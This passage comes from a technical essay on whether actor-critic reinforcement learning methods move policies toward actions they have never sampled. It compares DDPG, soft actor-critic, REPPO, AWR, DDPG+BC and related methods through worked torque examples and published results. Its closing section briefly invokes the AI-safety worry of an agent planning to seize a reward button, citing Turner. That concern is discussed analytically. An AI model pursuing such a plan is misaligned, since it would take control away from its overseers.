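Voelcker and colleagues tested some of these combinations by replacing parts of REPPO. One variant used the learned Q-function in a score-function update, and another used PPO's clipped objective. They found that using the Q-function strongly improved on the clipped objective, which did slightly worse inside REPPO than ordinary PPO did. Much of REPPO's advantage may therefore come from having a critic that can rate newly sampled actions, rather than from differentiating that critic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest the score-function variant for policies that are hard to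 reparameterize, such as those built on diffusion models.

Asadulaev and colleagues use the same identity to argue that PPO and GRPO, a variant of PPO that has no learned critic and is used for language models, behave on average like methods that follow a value gradient. The identity concerns an average over all possible draws, but a real batch contains only the actions that the policy executed, so PPO still can't evaluate actions it hasn't tried. The argument is also only approximate for language models, because they choose among discrete tokens.

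### Summing over every action

When the actions are discrete, such as the buttons of a game controller, there is no slope between one action and the next. Christodoulou (2019), in *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings*, changed the critic to output an estimate for every action at once and the actor to output a probability for each. The program can then compute the average loss exactly,

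Σ_a π(a|s) · [α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a)],

and it needs neither reparameterization nor random draws for the actor's update.

Suppose a simplified joint can apply only −1, 0 or +1, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The critic's estimates for these actions are −9, −9 and −7, so the policy's average is −8.8. If we ignore the entropy term, the update changes the score behind each action's probability by that probability times (the action's estimate minus the average). The score for +1 rises by 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, while the scores for −1 and 0 fall by 0.10 and 0.08.

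The probability of +1 rises even if the joint has never applied +1 in any similar state. The discrete version of soft actor-critic has a term for every action in every update, whereas REINFORCE would have no term for +1 in a batch that did not contain it. The sign of each term depends on the critic's estimate, so the probability of +1 rises even if the −7 is a mistake. The factor π(a|s) slows the process for unlikely actions. If the probability of +1 were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the push would be only about 0.002.

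Christodoulou compared this version with Rainbow, a Q-learning system, on 20 Atari games after 100,000 training steps. The new version scored higher on 10 of them, with a median difference of −1 percent, although it was untuned and Rainbow had been tuned extensively. Its largest gain, 4,330 percent, means little because Rainbow scored only 0.1 in that game. In Pong, the new version did slightly worse than random play.

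Voelcker and colleagues use the same sum in a discrete version of REPPO. On ten Atari games, this version performed about as well as PQN, a Q-learning method that also works without a replay buffer.

### What entropy adds to the data

Querying the critic about an action gives no new information about the world, so the critic can improve only through executed actions. The entropy bonus helps by keeping some spread in the policy, so the joint continues to apply torques on both sides of the mean and the results enter the buffer. If the joint applies only 0.33 in some state, the outcomes show how good 0.33 is but not whether slightly more torque would be better. Outcomes at 0.25 and 0.40 also constrain the critic's slope between those torques.

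DDPG gets similar data from its added noise, but the programmer has to choose how much noise to add. In soft actor-critic the spread is learned and can differ between states. Haarnoja and colleagues found the original algorithm sensitive to the scale of the rewards, because changing that scale has the same effect as changing the temperature. With small rewards the policy became almost uniform and made little use of the rewards. With large ones it soon became nearly deterministic and got stuck because it explored too little.

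The follow-up version adjusts α automatically, raising it when the policy's average entropy is below a target and lowering it when the entropy is above. The target is minus the number of action dimensions, so it is −1 for one joint (the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative). Ignoring the squashing, this corresponds to a spread of about 0.09, or 0.18 newton-metres. The policy therefore keeps varying the joint's torque, but rarely moves it far from the mean.

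To test the value of randomness, Haarnoja and colleagues compared soft actor-critic with a deterministic variant that had no entropy bonus, in five runs each on a simulated humanoid. The stochastic version performed consistently, while the deterministic one's results varied widely between runs. They also trained a small four-legged robot for about two hours to walk on flat ground, and it then coped with slopes, wooden blocks and stairs. They credit the entropy bonus for this robustness, but the robot experiment did not include a comparison without it.

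### Critic gradients without a replay buffer

An actor can learn from critic gradients without the old data that DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic store, as REPPO shows. *Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) introduces Action Value Gradient (AVG), an algorithm that learns from each transition once and then discards it. AVG samples a torque by reparameterization, executes it, and uses the reward to update the critic at that torque. It then differentiates the critic at the same torque to update the actor.

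AVG updates the actor using an action that the robot has executed. But the outcome of a single torque shows only how good that torque was. The critic's slope at that torque still depends on how the critic generalizes from other torques, so a critic-gradient method relies on unobserved values even when it queries only executed actions.

In the same paper, soft actor-critic, TD3 and PPO all failed when their buffers held only a single transition. AVG matched soft actor-critic, which had a full buffer, on several standard simulated tasks and beat it on tasks with a simulated dog, but AVG trained for 10 million steps and soft actor-critic for only 1 million. AVG also learned on two real robots, an arm and a small wheeled robot, in a little over two hours each.

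AVG depends heavily on normalization, which keeps unusually large errors from destabilizing training. With the same normalization, an older incremental method that uses score-function gradients performed about as well as AVG in most cases, while TD3 with a one-transition buffer still failed on every task. The experiments therefore show that critic gradients can work without a buffer, but not that they are better than score-function gradients in that setting.

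REPPO keeps its data longer. By default, it collects 131,072 transitions, trains on them for eight passes, and then discards them. Its actor update samples new torques from the current policy and evaluates the critic at those torques, which differ from the executed ones even though all the data is recent. Voelcker and colleagues tested REPPO on 31 simulated tasks, where it clearly outperformed PPO on locomotion and did better on most measures on manipulation. Compared over a similar amount of time, it reached returns about 33 percent higher than PPO's. It also roughly matched FastTD3, a version of TD3 for many parallel simulations that stores about 10 million transitions. FastTD3 did much worse when its buffer was reduced to 32,768.

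Voelcker and colleagues also removed REPPO's components one at a time. Performance fell below PPO's only when they removed the limit on how far each update can move the policy.

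## Whether the actor moves to actions it has never sampled

Critic-gradient and score-function updates can both move a policy outside the region of sampled actions, but they differ in how far they move it and what stops them. A problem with one state and a single decision is small enough to work out in full.

### Four updates from three samples

Suppose the joint has a stronger motor that can exceed 2 newton-metres, and each trial consists of applying one torque a. The reward is −(a − 2)², so the best torque is 2, but the algorithm isn't given this formula. The policy draws torques from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a fixed standard deviation of 0.5. So far it has drawn −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the rewards were −6.25, −4 and −2.25. It would draw a torque of 2 or more about once in 32,000 trials.

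Because nothing follows the single choice, Q(s,a) is the reward for a. If the critic is a parabola, the three samples determine it, and it equals −(a − 2)² everywhere. Its slope at the policy's mean, 0, is 4, so with a step size of 0.25 the actor moves to 1. The slope there is 2, and the next steps take the actor to 1.5, 1.75 and on toward 2, without the joint having to apply any new torque.

If the critic is a straight line, the best fit to the same samples is −4.17 + 4a. This line is within 0.17 of all three rewards, and its slope is also 4. But the slope never changes, so the actor moves to torques of 1, 2, 3, 4 and beyond. At a torque of 4, the critic's estimate is +11.8 and the true reward is −4, no better than at the start. If the rewards were slightly noisy, there would be no reason, from these three samples, to prefer the parabola to the line.

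Weighted behavioral cloning refits the mean to the recorded torques. Weighting each torque by exp(r) gives weights of 0.002, 0.018 and 0.105, and a weighted average of about 0.41. Sharper weights, such as exp(10r), would move the mean almost to 0.5, but no set of positive weights can move it past 0.5, the largest recorded torque.

A score-function step with the mean reward as its baseline starts from advantages of −2.08, 0.17 and 1.92. Multiplying each by (a − μ)/σ² and averaging gives a gradient of 2.67, which moves the mean to 0.67, beyond every sample. (Over many draws, the gradient would average 4, the same as the slope of the two critics.)

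Repeating each update four times gives these means:

| Update | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola critic, no new samples | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Straight-line critic, no new samples | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Weighted cloning, no new samples | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Score function, same three samples | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Score function, three new samples each time | 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.41 | 1.60 |

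The last row assumes that the new samples always fall at the current mean and 0.5 to either side of it.

### Extrapolation without a critic

When the score-function update reuses its three samples, the mean moves past 2, as it does with the straight-line critic. The advantages sum to zero, so moving the mean changes the contributions of the good and bad samples by equal and opposite amounts, and their total stays at 2.67.

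Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, work out when such a drift ends. Let m₊ be the average of the actions with positive advantages, weighted by those advantages, and m₋ the corresponding average for the negative ones. Let ρ be the total negative advantage divided by the total positive advantage. For a bell-curve policy with a fixed spread and ρ below 1, the mean settles at

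m₊ + ρ/(1 − ρ) · (m₊ − m₋).

With a baseline of −5 in the example, the advantages are −1.25, 1 and 2.75. Then m₊ is 0.37, m₋ is −0.5 and ρ is 1/3, so the mean settles at 0.8. As ρ approaches 1, the point where the mean settles moves toward infinity. A baseline equal to the mean reward makes ρ exactly 1, so the mean never settles. Huo and colleagues report that a moderate displacement of this kind can improve reward on held-out tests.

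*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a similar problem in language model training, where reusing failed samples gives the policy an incentive to move as far as possible from the distribution that produced them.

In ordinary use, fresh data or PPO's clipping keeps the drift small. *PPO-CMA* (Hämäläinen, Babadi and colleagues, 2018) studied a two-dimensional problem much like the one above and found that a plain policy gradient diverged when it took many steps on one batch. In the worked example, if PPO took small steps and clipped at 20 percent, the two outer samples would stop moving the mean once it reached about 0.10.

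Hämäläinen and colleagues also found a way to use bad outcomes without the instability. Their method reflects each bad action about the policy's mean and trains the policy toward the reflected action, with less weight on actions far from the mean. The policy may never have taken the reflected action. Treating it as good relies on the assumption that the advantage varies linearly near the mean, so that if less torque was worse, more torque would be better.

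Updates that don't use critic gradients can therefore also move a policy toward actions it has never sampled. If the sampled-behavior argument is that an update can only raise the probability of actions that occurred, it holds reasonably well for weighted cloning but not for REINFORCE with a Gaussian policy.

The argument is easier to defend as a claim about outcomes. When REINFORCE draws new samples for every update, it moves its mean a short way past the tried actions and then tries actions around the new mean. In the last row of the table, the joint has already applied a torque of 1.91 by the time the mean reaches 1.60. If torques above 1 had been harmful, the rewards would have stopped the mean from rising further. With the parabola critic, the actor reaches 1.88 although the joint has never applied a torque above 0.5.

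Reusing old samples in a score-function update also moves the policy further without new outcomes, but the push is the same at 0.67, 1.33 and 2. A critic supplies a new slope at each new action, so the actor can keep moving without new outcomes as long as the critic's generalization gives it a slope to follow. Whether it stops at a good action depends only on how well the critic generalizes.

DDPG and similar methods normally get fresh outcomes, because the joint soon applies whatever the actor outputs. After one step with the straight-line critic, the joint would apply a torque of 1 and receive −1, whereas the line predicted −0.17. Refitting the line to all four samples lowers its slope from 4 to 3.5, so one new outcome corrects the critic only a little. A fixed dataset provides no new outcomes to correct it.

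A neural critic has neither of these two simple shapes. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small test of soft actor-critic in which the buffer held actions from only part of the range. The critic extrapolated wrongly outside that part, and the policy followed the critic's wrong estimates.

### One frozen critic and three policies

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, by Seohong Park and three colleagues, provides the cleanest comparison on larger problems. They trained a critic on a fixed dataset, froze it, and used it to train policies in different ways, so any difference between the policies could not come from the critic.

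The critics were trained with three methods. SARSA estimates the value of the behavior policy, implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates the value of the best behavior that the data supports, and contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) estimates how likely an action is to lead to a given goal. SARSA and IQL never evaluate the critic at unsampled actions during training, so with those two methods such actions enter only when a policy is extracted from the critic.

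Park and colleagues compared three ways to do that:

- Weighted behavioral cloning, in the form called advantage-weighted regression (AWR), gives each recorded action a weight of exp(αA).
- DDPG with a cloning term, or DDPG+BC, maximizes Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a|s), where a is the recorded action. The first term follows the critic's slope and the second rewards imitation.
- SfBC trains a policy to imitate the data without weights, draws N actions from it, and applies the one with the highest estimate.

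They varied the amount of data for the critic and the policy separately, tuned the extraction setting for every combination, and repeated each run with eight random seeds. In total there were 15,488 runs across eight simulated environments. Some of the average scores were:

| Task and critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running cheetah, exploratory data, SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
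| Four-legged robot in a maze, many goals, CRL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, one goal, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm controlled from images, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings, with the robot arm with IQL as the only exception. This count treats scores within 5 percent of the best as equal and includes one setting where all three methods scored zero. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of critic. On the walker, replacing IQL with SARSA changed DDPG+BC's score only from 191 to 193, while replacing DDPG+BC with AWR cut the score by almost half.

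The gaps were largest on the walker and the cheetah. Their data came from exploratory policies that were not trained to run, so the datasets covered many different actions but contained little worth imitating.

### Why critic gradients did better than cloning

Park and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is the convex-hull limit, which confines AWR but not DDPG+BC. They illustrate this with a plot of both policies' actions on the walker task, where AWR's actions clustered around the origin and DDPG+BC's were more spread out.

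The plot fits the explanation but does not show how often DDPG+BC left the hull. In a varied dataset, recorded actions in similar states often point in different directions, so their average lies near the middle and a policy can move far from it without leaving the hull. The program also limited how far the actor could move by clipping each component of its action to the range from −1 to 1 before passing it to the critic.

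SfBC picks among actions sampled from a model that imitates the data, without using the critic's slope, yet it scored 140 on the walker, compared with AWR's 99. Leaving the data may therefore not explain the whole gap between AWR and DDPG+BC, and a large part may come from choosing among plausible actions instead of averaging them.

The hull limit holds only in the states where the program fits the policy. A network that learns to apply a torque of 0.5 when the remaining angle is 1 may output 1.0 when the angle is 2, even if the data contains no torque above 0.5. Cloning can thus produce new actions by generalizing between states, although the critic does not guide them.

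The second explanation is that AWR effectively uses less of the data. A transition with a weight of e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of e², so a few transitions can dominate AWR's training. On the smallest maze dataset, AWR with a high α overfitted severely. DDPG+BC gives every state in the batch equal weight.

Uneven weights are not always harmful, however. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) measured the weights for four critics in tasks where the policy must reach a given goal. On Scene, a task with several objects to manipulate, AWR with a goal-reaching version of IQL had an effective sample size of only 12 percent of the batch, but it had the highest success rate of the four, 87 percent. Concentrating the weight on a few transitions helps if those transitions are good ones to copy.

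The third explanation is that AWR's weights are always positive. In a continuous state space, a dataset may contain only one action for each exact state. If that action was a torque of −0.5, its weight is still positive, and a sufficiently flexible network can fit it exactly because the dataset has no better action for that state. In the extreme case, AWR reduces to unweighted imitation. DDPG+BC does not need a second recorded action, because the critic's slope at the actor's output gives a direction for changing the action.

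### The cloning term as a tether

The imitation term held the actor near the data in all of these DDPG+BC runs with a nonzero α, so those results do not show what the critic gradient achieves without that term.

The worked example shows the effect when the actor maximizes λQ(a) minus the average squared distance to the three recorded torques, which average 0. With λ at 0.5, the actor settles at 0.67 under the parabola critic and at 1 under the straight-line critic. With λ at 2, it settles at 1.33 and 4. The distance penalty stops the runaway that the straight-line critic caused, but it also keeps the actor short of the best torque, 2, when the critic is perfect. At 1.33 the perfect critic still favors a larger torque, but the penalty's slope exactly cancels the critic's.

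*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this. If the recorded actions are not the best ones and λ is finite, the trained policy is strictly worse than the optimal one. The paper also tested a two-dimensional problem with its best action at (0, 0) and data centered on (2, 2). With each of three common forms of the cloning term, the policy ended up between the two points.

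The paper addresses this by changing what the actor imitates. For each state, the method compares the recorded action with the output of a slowly changing copy of the actor, and the actor imitates whichever lies closer to the direction in which the critic's estimate rises fastest. The copy's action gets less weight when the critic's estimate for it is far from the typical value in that state. On a simulated one-legged hopper, this raised the score of TD3 with a cloning term from 98.0 to 111.6. Because the copy changes along with the actor, the policy can move farther from the data over many updates.

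The same idea lets weighted cloning move beyond the convex hull of the recorded actions. A cloned policy stays within the hull of its targets, but the targets need not come from the data. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an auxiliary policy to search near the recorded actions for ones with higher critic estimates, then clones those. If the search changes the recorded torque of 0.5 to 0.8, the cloned policy can reach 0.8.

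Some researchers want the policy to stay inside the hull of the recorded actions. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses AWR for this reason, and to avoid evaluating the value function outside the data. AWR misses better actions that were never recorded, but a misleading slope in the value function outside the data cannot affect its policy.

Park and colleagues also varied how strongly each method kept the policy close to the data. On the maze with many goals, DDPG+BC's score depended mostly on the amount of data for the policy when the cloning term was strong, and mostly on the amount of data for the critic when it was weak. An intermediate strength gave the best results, including with the smallest dataset. AWR's score depended mostly on the amount of data for the policy at every setting they tried, which suggests that it made little use of the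 critic. On the walker, AWR did poorly even with α at 100.

### One step uphill at run time

An actor's weights do not have to change for the critic's slope to change what the robot does. Park and colleagues took policies trained with AWR and adjusted each action just before applying it:

a ← a + β · ∇_a Q(s,a).

In the worked example, the critic is frozen and weighted cloning outputs a torque of 0.41, where the parabola's slope is about 3.2. One step up that slope with β at 0.25 raises the torque to about 1.2, more than twice the largest recorded torque.

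Across eight tasks, this adjustment often improved on the unadjusted policy and on SfBC, in many cases by a clear margin. The step size β ranged from 0.0003 for a robot arm in a kitchen, where the correction was barely noticeable, to 1 for the walker and the cheetah, where the same formula changed the action a lot.

Park and colleagues explain the improvement mainly by new states, not new actions. A trained policy controlling the robot reaches states that the dataset does not contain. To measure the effect, they let policies from six tasks continue learning through interaction and compared their actions with an expert's. In many of the tasks, the policies got no closer to the expert in the dataset's states but did get closer in the states they visited themselves, and this coincided with better performance. Adjusting actions at run time helps in those states because the frozen critic can be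 used to correct an action that the policy chose badly. But the critic has no data there either, so following its slope relies on generalization over both states and actions.

Researchers have since applied the idea to flow policies, which turn random noise into an action in a series of small steps. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a baseline that draws an action from such a policy and then repeats the uphill step several times. With the straight-line critic, each repetition would move the torque farther from the data. *QPILOTS* (2026) instead adds the critic's gradient to the small steps that generate the action, so the policy's learned steps still move it toward the data. On OGBench, a collection of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, QPILOTS had the best overall score of the methods compared.

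### Replications and a conflicting result

Töpperwien and colleagues repeated part of the comparison between AWR and DDPG+BC in two OGBench environments, trying many combinations of learning rate and cloning strength with five seeds each. On a maze task with the goal-reaching version of IQL, changing from AWR to DDPG+BC raised the best success rate from 70 to 82 percent and the average over all settings from 34 to 56 percent, with nearly the same amount of training for both methods. This agrees with the 2024 results.

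On a task with a single cube, critic gradients raised the best success rate from 77 to 92 percent, but they were no easier to tune, and the average fell slightly, from 53 to 49 percent. CRL also did better with DDPG+BC than with AWR in both environments, reaching 99 percent in the maze, but this comparison is less informative because the actor had more than three times as many updates with DDPG+BC.

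With a third critic, QRL, switching to DDPG+BC lowered the best success rate in the maze from 84 to 58 percent. QRL estimates distances between states and does not take an action as an input, so the action gradient had to be computed through a learned model of the environment. Töpperwien and colleagues suggest that this caused the decline. The result fits the rest of the evidence, since AWR only has to rank recorded transitions, while DDPG+BC needs an accurate gradient with respect to the action.

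Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) report a conflicting result in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. They too trained one IQL critic per task and extracted policies from it in several ways. On nine OGBench tasks, DDPG+BC scored below AWR on eight and tied with it at zero on the other. AWR led by a wide margin on several tasks, including one maze (45.0 to 1.7) and the cube task (40.0 to 8.3).

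A difference between research groups is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because three of the four people behind the 2024 study also worked on the 2025 comparison. Tuning is a more plausible cause. The 2025 comparison tried the same three strengths for the cloning term on every task, whereas the 2024 study chose a separate range for each environment. The 2025 comparison also used four seeds instead of eight, and some of its scores varied enormously between seeds. Nobody appears to have tested these explanations, so for now the 2024 paper's advice to "always use" DDPG+BC in place of weighted cloning is too strong.

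Flow Q-learning, another critic-gradient method in the same comparison, did better than DDPG+BC. It combines the critic's gradient with a flow model of the data, and it beat a diffusion version of AWR on four of the nine tasks, lost on four and tied on one. DDPG+BC's poor scores may therefore reflect its actor's simple Gaussian distribution or its particular cloning term, and they do not show that the critic's gradient was useless in these tasks.

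CFGRL, a method proposed by Frans and colleagues, beat DDPG+BC on all nine tasks. It can also move beyond the sampled actions without using a critic's slope. It trains one model to imitate both the full dataset and the subset of actions with nonnegative advantages. At run time, it starts from the full-data policy and moves in the direction of the better subset, and a factor w sets how far. In the worked example, the full sample has a mean of 0, and the better torques, 0 and 0.5, have a mean of 0.25. If both policies are bell curves with the same spread, setting w to 3 gives a mean of 0.75, which is past every sample. Performance improved as w increased, up to a point, then broke down.

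Whether the critic's slope is useful depends on what the actor outputs. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) describes critic gradients as typically the best way to extract a policy that outputs actions. But its method also has a higher-level policy that outputs subgoals, which are states for the robot to reach next. In one of its puzzles, the state includes buttons that are either on or off, with no meaningful slope between the two. For subgoals, the method instead draws several candidates from a policy that imitates the data and keeps the one with the highest estimated value, as SfBC does with actions.

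## Why the actor's search stays local

In the three-sample example, the actor moved well past every torque it had tried because the critic's estimate kept rising along the way. A neural critic's estimates can also rise, fall and rise again. Suppose that in some state the estimate climbs to −8 at a torque of 0.5, drops to −10 at 1.1, and climbs to −5 at 1.7. Assume these estimates are correct because random noise has made the joint apply 1.7 many times. If the actor outputs 0.3, its updates move it up to 0.5, where the slope is zero, and it stays there. The update uses only the critic's slope at the actor's current output, so it would be the same even if the second peak were at +500.

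The actor can still leave the lower peak by accident. Updates for other states change the shared weights, a large step can carry the actor across the valley, and further training can reshape the critic. Soft actor-critic samples torques around its mean, but with a spread of 0.1, nearly all of them fall on the sides of the lower peak, where the slopes push the mean back to 0.5.

### A simple task that DDPG sometimes fails

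*The Problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) provides the clearest evidence of this problem. In its test task, a point starts at position 0 and moves up to 0.1 left or right at each step. Moving below 0 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so even the smallest first step to the left succeeds. Otherwise, the episode ends after 50 steps.

DDPG succeeded in 94 percent of runs with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, the correlated noise used in the original DDPG paper. This noise restarts from zero in every episode and is weak in the first few steps, so poor exploration might explain the failures. Matheron and colleagues replaced it with a rule that picks a random action on 10 percent of steps and adds no noise otherwise. Every episode then had at least a 5 percent chance of earning the reward on its first step, whatever the actor's output. Over 10,000 random seeds, about 1 percent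 of runs still failed after 100,000 steps.

In all the failed runs, the actor output +0.1, the largest possible step to the right, in every state. The replay buffer nevertheless contained rewarded steps to the left. After each failed episode, the algorithm trained on 5,000 stored transitions, of which more than five on average were rewarded. Pessimistic critics, which sometimes make an actor explore too little, cannot explain the failures, because DDPG has only one critic and does not lower its estimates.

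### Movement without any reward

To find out how the actor came to move right, Matheron and colleagues removed the reward from the task and trained DDPG on random states and actions. The actor's outputs started near zero, but in ten runs they quickly moved to one of the limits, +0.1 or −0.1, and stayed there. A new critic's estimates are close to zero but not perfectly flat, and training it on one state and action also changes its estimates for others. Both effects create accidental slopes in the estimates, and the actor follows them.

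This result contradicts any version of the sampled-behavior argument in which a policy changes only when reward reinforces something. A DDPG actor can move as far as its limits allow without receiving any reward. But this movement is not a way to find good strategies, since about half of the actors in the original task drifted right.

### A correct critic with no slope

An actor that has drifted to the right can get stuck there permanently. Suppose the actor outputs +0.1 everywhere, and the critic's estimate is 1 for any move that takes the point below 0 and 0 for every other move. Each part of the algorithm then leaves the other unchanged:

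- If a stored move took the point below 0, the episode ended with a reward of 1, so the critic's target is 1, which it already outputs.
- If a stored move left the point at or above 0, the reward was 0. The target adds the critic's estimate for the actor's next move, a step to the right, which is also 0. The critic again has no error to correct.
- At the actor's output of +0.1, the critic is flat. The action gradient is zero and the actor does not move.

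This holds for any set of stored transitions, so better data cannot help. Matheron and colleagues confirmed this by letting the optimal policy collect all the data after the first 20,000 steps, and the runs that were already stuck did not recover.

The critic in this argument is the exact Q-function of the current policy, so its values assume that the actor will move right on every step after the current one. A move from 0.3 to 0.2 brings the point closer to the reward, but its true value is 0 because the actor would then move back to the right.

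Matheron and colleagues proved that the true Q-function has no useful slope in any deterministic environment where the only reward comes at the end of an episode. If the policy reaches a reward of 1 after N further steps, the value is γᴺ. With γ at 0.99, that is 0.904 for ten steps and 0.895 for eleven, with nothing in between because N is a whole number. The Q-function is therefore a staircase, flat except at the jumps. TD3 updates its actor the same way DDPG does and can get stuck for the same reason.

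### Why most runs succeed

If half of the actors drift right but only 1 percent of runs fail, something must usually bring them back. Matheron and colleagues attribute this to the neural critic's inability to represent a sudden jump in value. The critic learns a ramp instead, which an actor can climb if it is close enough. With more training, the lower part of the ramp flattens, and the network may also overshoot. In one failed run, the actor's output was at a local peak of the critic, with a valley between it and the rewarded moves.

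*CACTO-BIC* (2026) describes a similar effect in a one-dimensional problem where a planner ends up in whichever of two low-cost regions is nearer. The true value jumps at the boundary between the regions, but the learned critic smooths the jump, so near the boundary its slope can lead the actor into the better region. Farther away, the smoothing does not help.

Runs that found the reward earlier were also more likely to succeed. DDPG always learned the task in the 63 percent of runs that found the reward within 50 steps. The success rate was 96 percent when the first reward came later, and 87 percent when it had not come within 1,600 steps. Matheron and colleagues explain that an early reward shapes the critic before the actor has drifted too far. Drift may also cause part of the correlation by delaying the first reward, because an actor that has already drifted right has to wait for a random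 step to find it.

Two changes raised the success rate to 100 percent. One replaced the actor's gradient step with a search. For each stored state, the program evaluates the critic at 100 random actions and trains the actor to imitate the one with the highest estimate. This works even if the critic is flat at the actor's current output. The other change used soft actor-critic. Its policy is random, so the chance of reaching the reward changes gradually with the point's position, and the true Q-function slopes toward the reward instead of forming a staircase.

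Matheron and colleagues also tried the search on a simulated running cheetah rewarded only when its speed exceeded a threshold. The search did better than ordinary DDPG over six seeds. They then let a good pretrained policy control every twentieth episode, so that the buffer always contained examples of fast running. DDPG improved a lot but still did not fully solve the task, while the search version performed as well as before. Matheron and colleagues acknowledge that other weaknesses of DDPG may contribute in a task this complex. Random search scales badly as the number of joints grows.

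The stuck runs are a second problem for the sampled-behavior argument, because rewarding a sampled action did not make it more likely. REINFORCE would have raised the probability of each rewarded step to the left, but DDPG's critic still had no slope at the actor's output. So for critic-gradient methods, sampling a rewarded action is neither necessary nor sufficient for the policy to move toward it.

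### Actors caught on a lower peak

A critic with no flat regions can also trap the actor, as in the example with peaks at 0.5 and 1.7. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, studied tasks designed to have many peaks. In one, a cart must balance a pendulum, but the simulator accepts only forces within certain ranges and replaces any other force with a push to the left, so two almost equal forces can have very different results. They also plotted the critic of a trained TD3 agent in one state. The actor's output was on a lower peak, and the critic's estimate was clearly higher elsewhere.

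Their remedy, SAVO, trains several actors in sequence. The first climbs the critic as usual and settles on an action a₀. The program then defines a second surface,

Ψ(s,a) = max{ Q(s,a), Q(s,a₀) },

which fills in everything below the first actor's peak. In the example with the joint, a₀ is 0.5 with an estimate of −8. The valley at 1.1 rises from −10 to −8, and only the peak at 1.7 still stands out. A second actor climbs this new surface, a third climbs a surface filled in up to the best action so far, and the program applies whichever action has the highest estimate under the original critic. The filled-in parts are flat, so a neural network learns a smoothed copy of each surface to give the later actors a slope.

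Across seven tasks with ten seeds each, SAVO did better than a single TD3 actor, an ensemble of independent actors, and sampling around one actor's output. The tasks included recommending one of 10,000 items. There, the actor outputs a point in a space of item features, and the program picks the nearest item. In a separate comparison on a simulated robot, adding actors raised the return from 1,108 to 2,927 and then to 3,517, but roughly doubled the time to choose actions.

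These gains could come from a better critic rather than a better search. To check, Jain and colleagues trained an agent with three actors until it performed almost optimally, then removed two of them. Performance fell sharply even though the critic had not changed, so the remaining actor had failed to find good actions that the critic rated highly. Periodically resetting TD3's networks and retraining them from the replay buffer did not help in the one task where they tried it.

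Soft actor-critic solved the one-dimensional task every time, but it did not reliably fix the problem on the restricted tasks. It beat TD3 on some of them and lost on others, including a double pendulum. Adding successive actors improved its results on the double pendulum.

SAVO had no advantage on the standard, unrestricted versions of these tasks because nearly all the methods did well. Plots of the critic for an ordinary one-legged hopper showed a broad region of good actions with a clear path to it. The restricted tasks therefore show that lower peaks can trap an actor, but not that this happens often in ordinary robot control. Lower peaks may matter more in dexterous manipulation, where a small change can determine whether a hand grasps an object or drops it. SAVO learned faster than TD3 on three such tasks.

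### Finding the highest peak without an actor

*Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues, 2025) removes the actor altogether. Its method, Q3C, uses a network that outputs a set of actions for each state, called control points, and an estimated value for each control point. The critic's value at any other action is a weighted average of these values, with more weight on nearby control points. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the critic's maximum always lies at a control point, and the program finds it by comparing the control points' values.

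Korkmaz and colleagues compared Q3C with TD3 and with NAF, an older method whose critic has a single peak by design. These were the average returns on restricted tasks over ten seeds:

| Restricted task | TD3 | NAF | Q3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 783 | 910 | 1,000 |
| One-legged hopper | 1,407 | 462 | 1,974 |
| Running cheetah | 2,277 | 4,867 | 4,358 |

Q3C reached 1,000 on the pendulum in every run. Its advantage on the hopper is less certain because results for both TD3 and Q3C varied widely between runs. NAF's lead on the cheetah suggests that a critic with one broad peak can be enough even in a restricted task. Q3C scored about the same as TD3 on most standard tasks, but lower on a four-legged walker (3,698 versus 5,168).

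Q3C and the random search of Matheron and colleagues show that the actor's search stays local because it uses gradient ascent, not because it relies on a learned critic. A program that compares estimates across the whole range of actions can switch from a torque of 0.5 to one of 1.7 in a single update, even if the joint has never applied a torque near 1.7. How well this works depends on how accurate the critic's estimates are for distant actions.

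### An unsampled action and an unsampled strategy

So far, "unsampled" has referred to single actions. A torque of 0.9 is unsampled if the recorded torques end at 0.85, but the critic has data on nearby torques, and in most physical systems a slightly larger torque has a slightly larger effect. Worries about AI usually concern strategies, such as a plan to seize the button in Turner's example. Such a plan takes many steps and may bring a reward only at the end.

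Even a perfect critic gives little help in finding such a plan, because Q(s,a) is the value of taking one action and then following the current policy. Suppose a plan has ten steps and its reward is 100 times the product x₁ · x₂ · … · x₁₀, where each x runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully the policy carries out that step. The slope with respect to x₁ is 100 times the product of the other nine. This slope is 100 if the other nine all equal 1, but only one ten-millionth if they all equal 0.1. If the reward requires every step to be complete, the slope is zero until the other nine are complete. The one-dimensional task had the same difficulty, since moving closer to the reward did not increase the value as long as the actor would then turn back.

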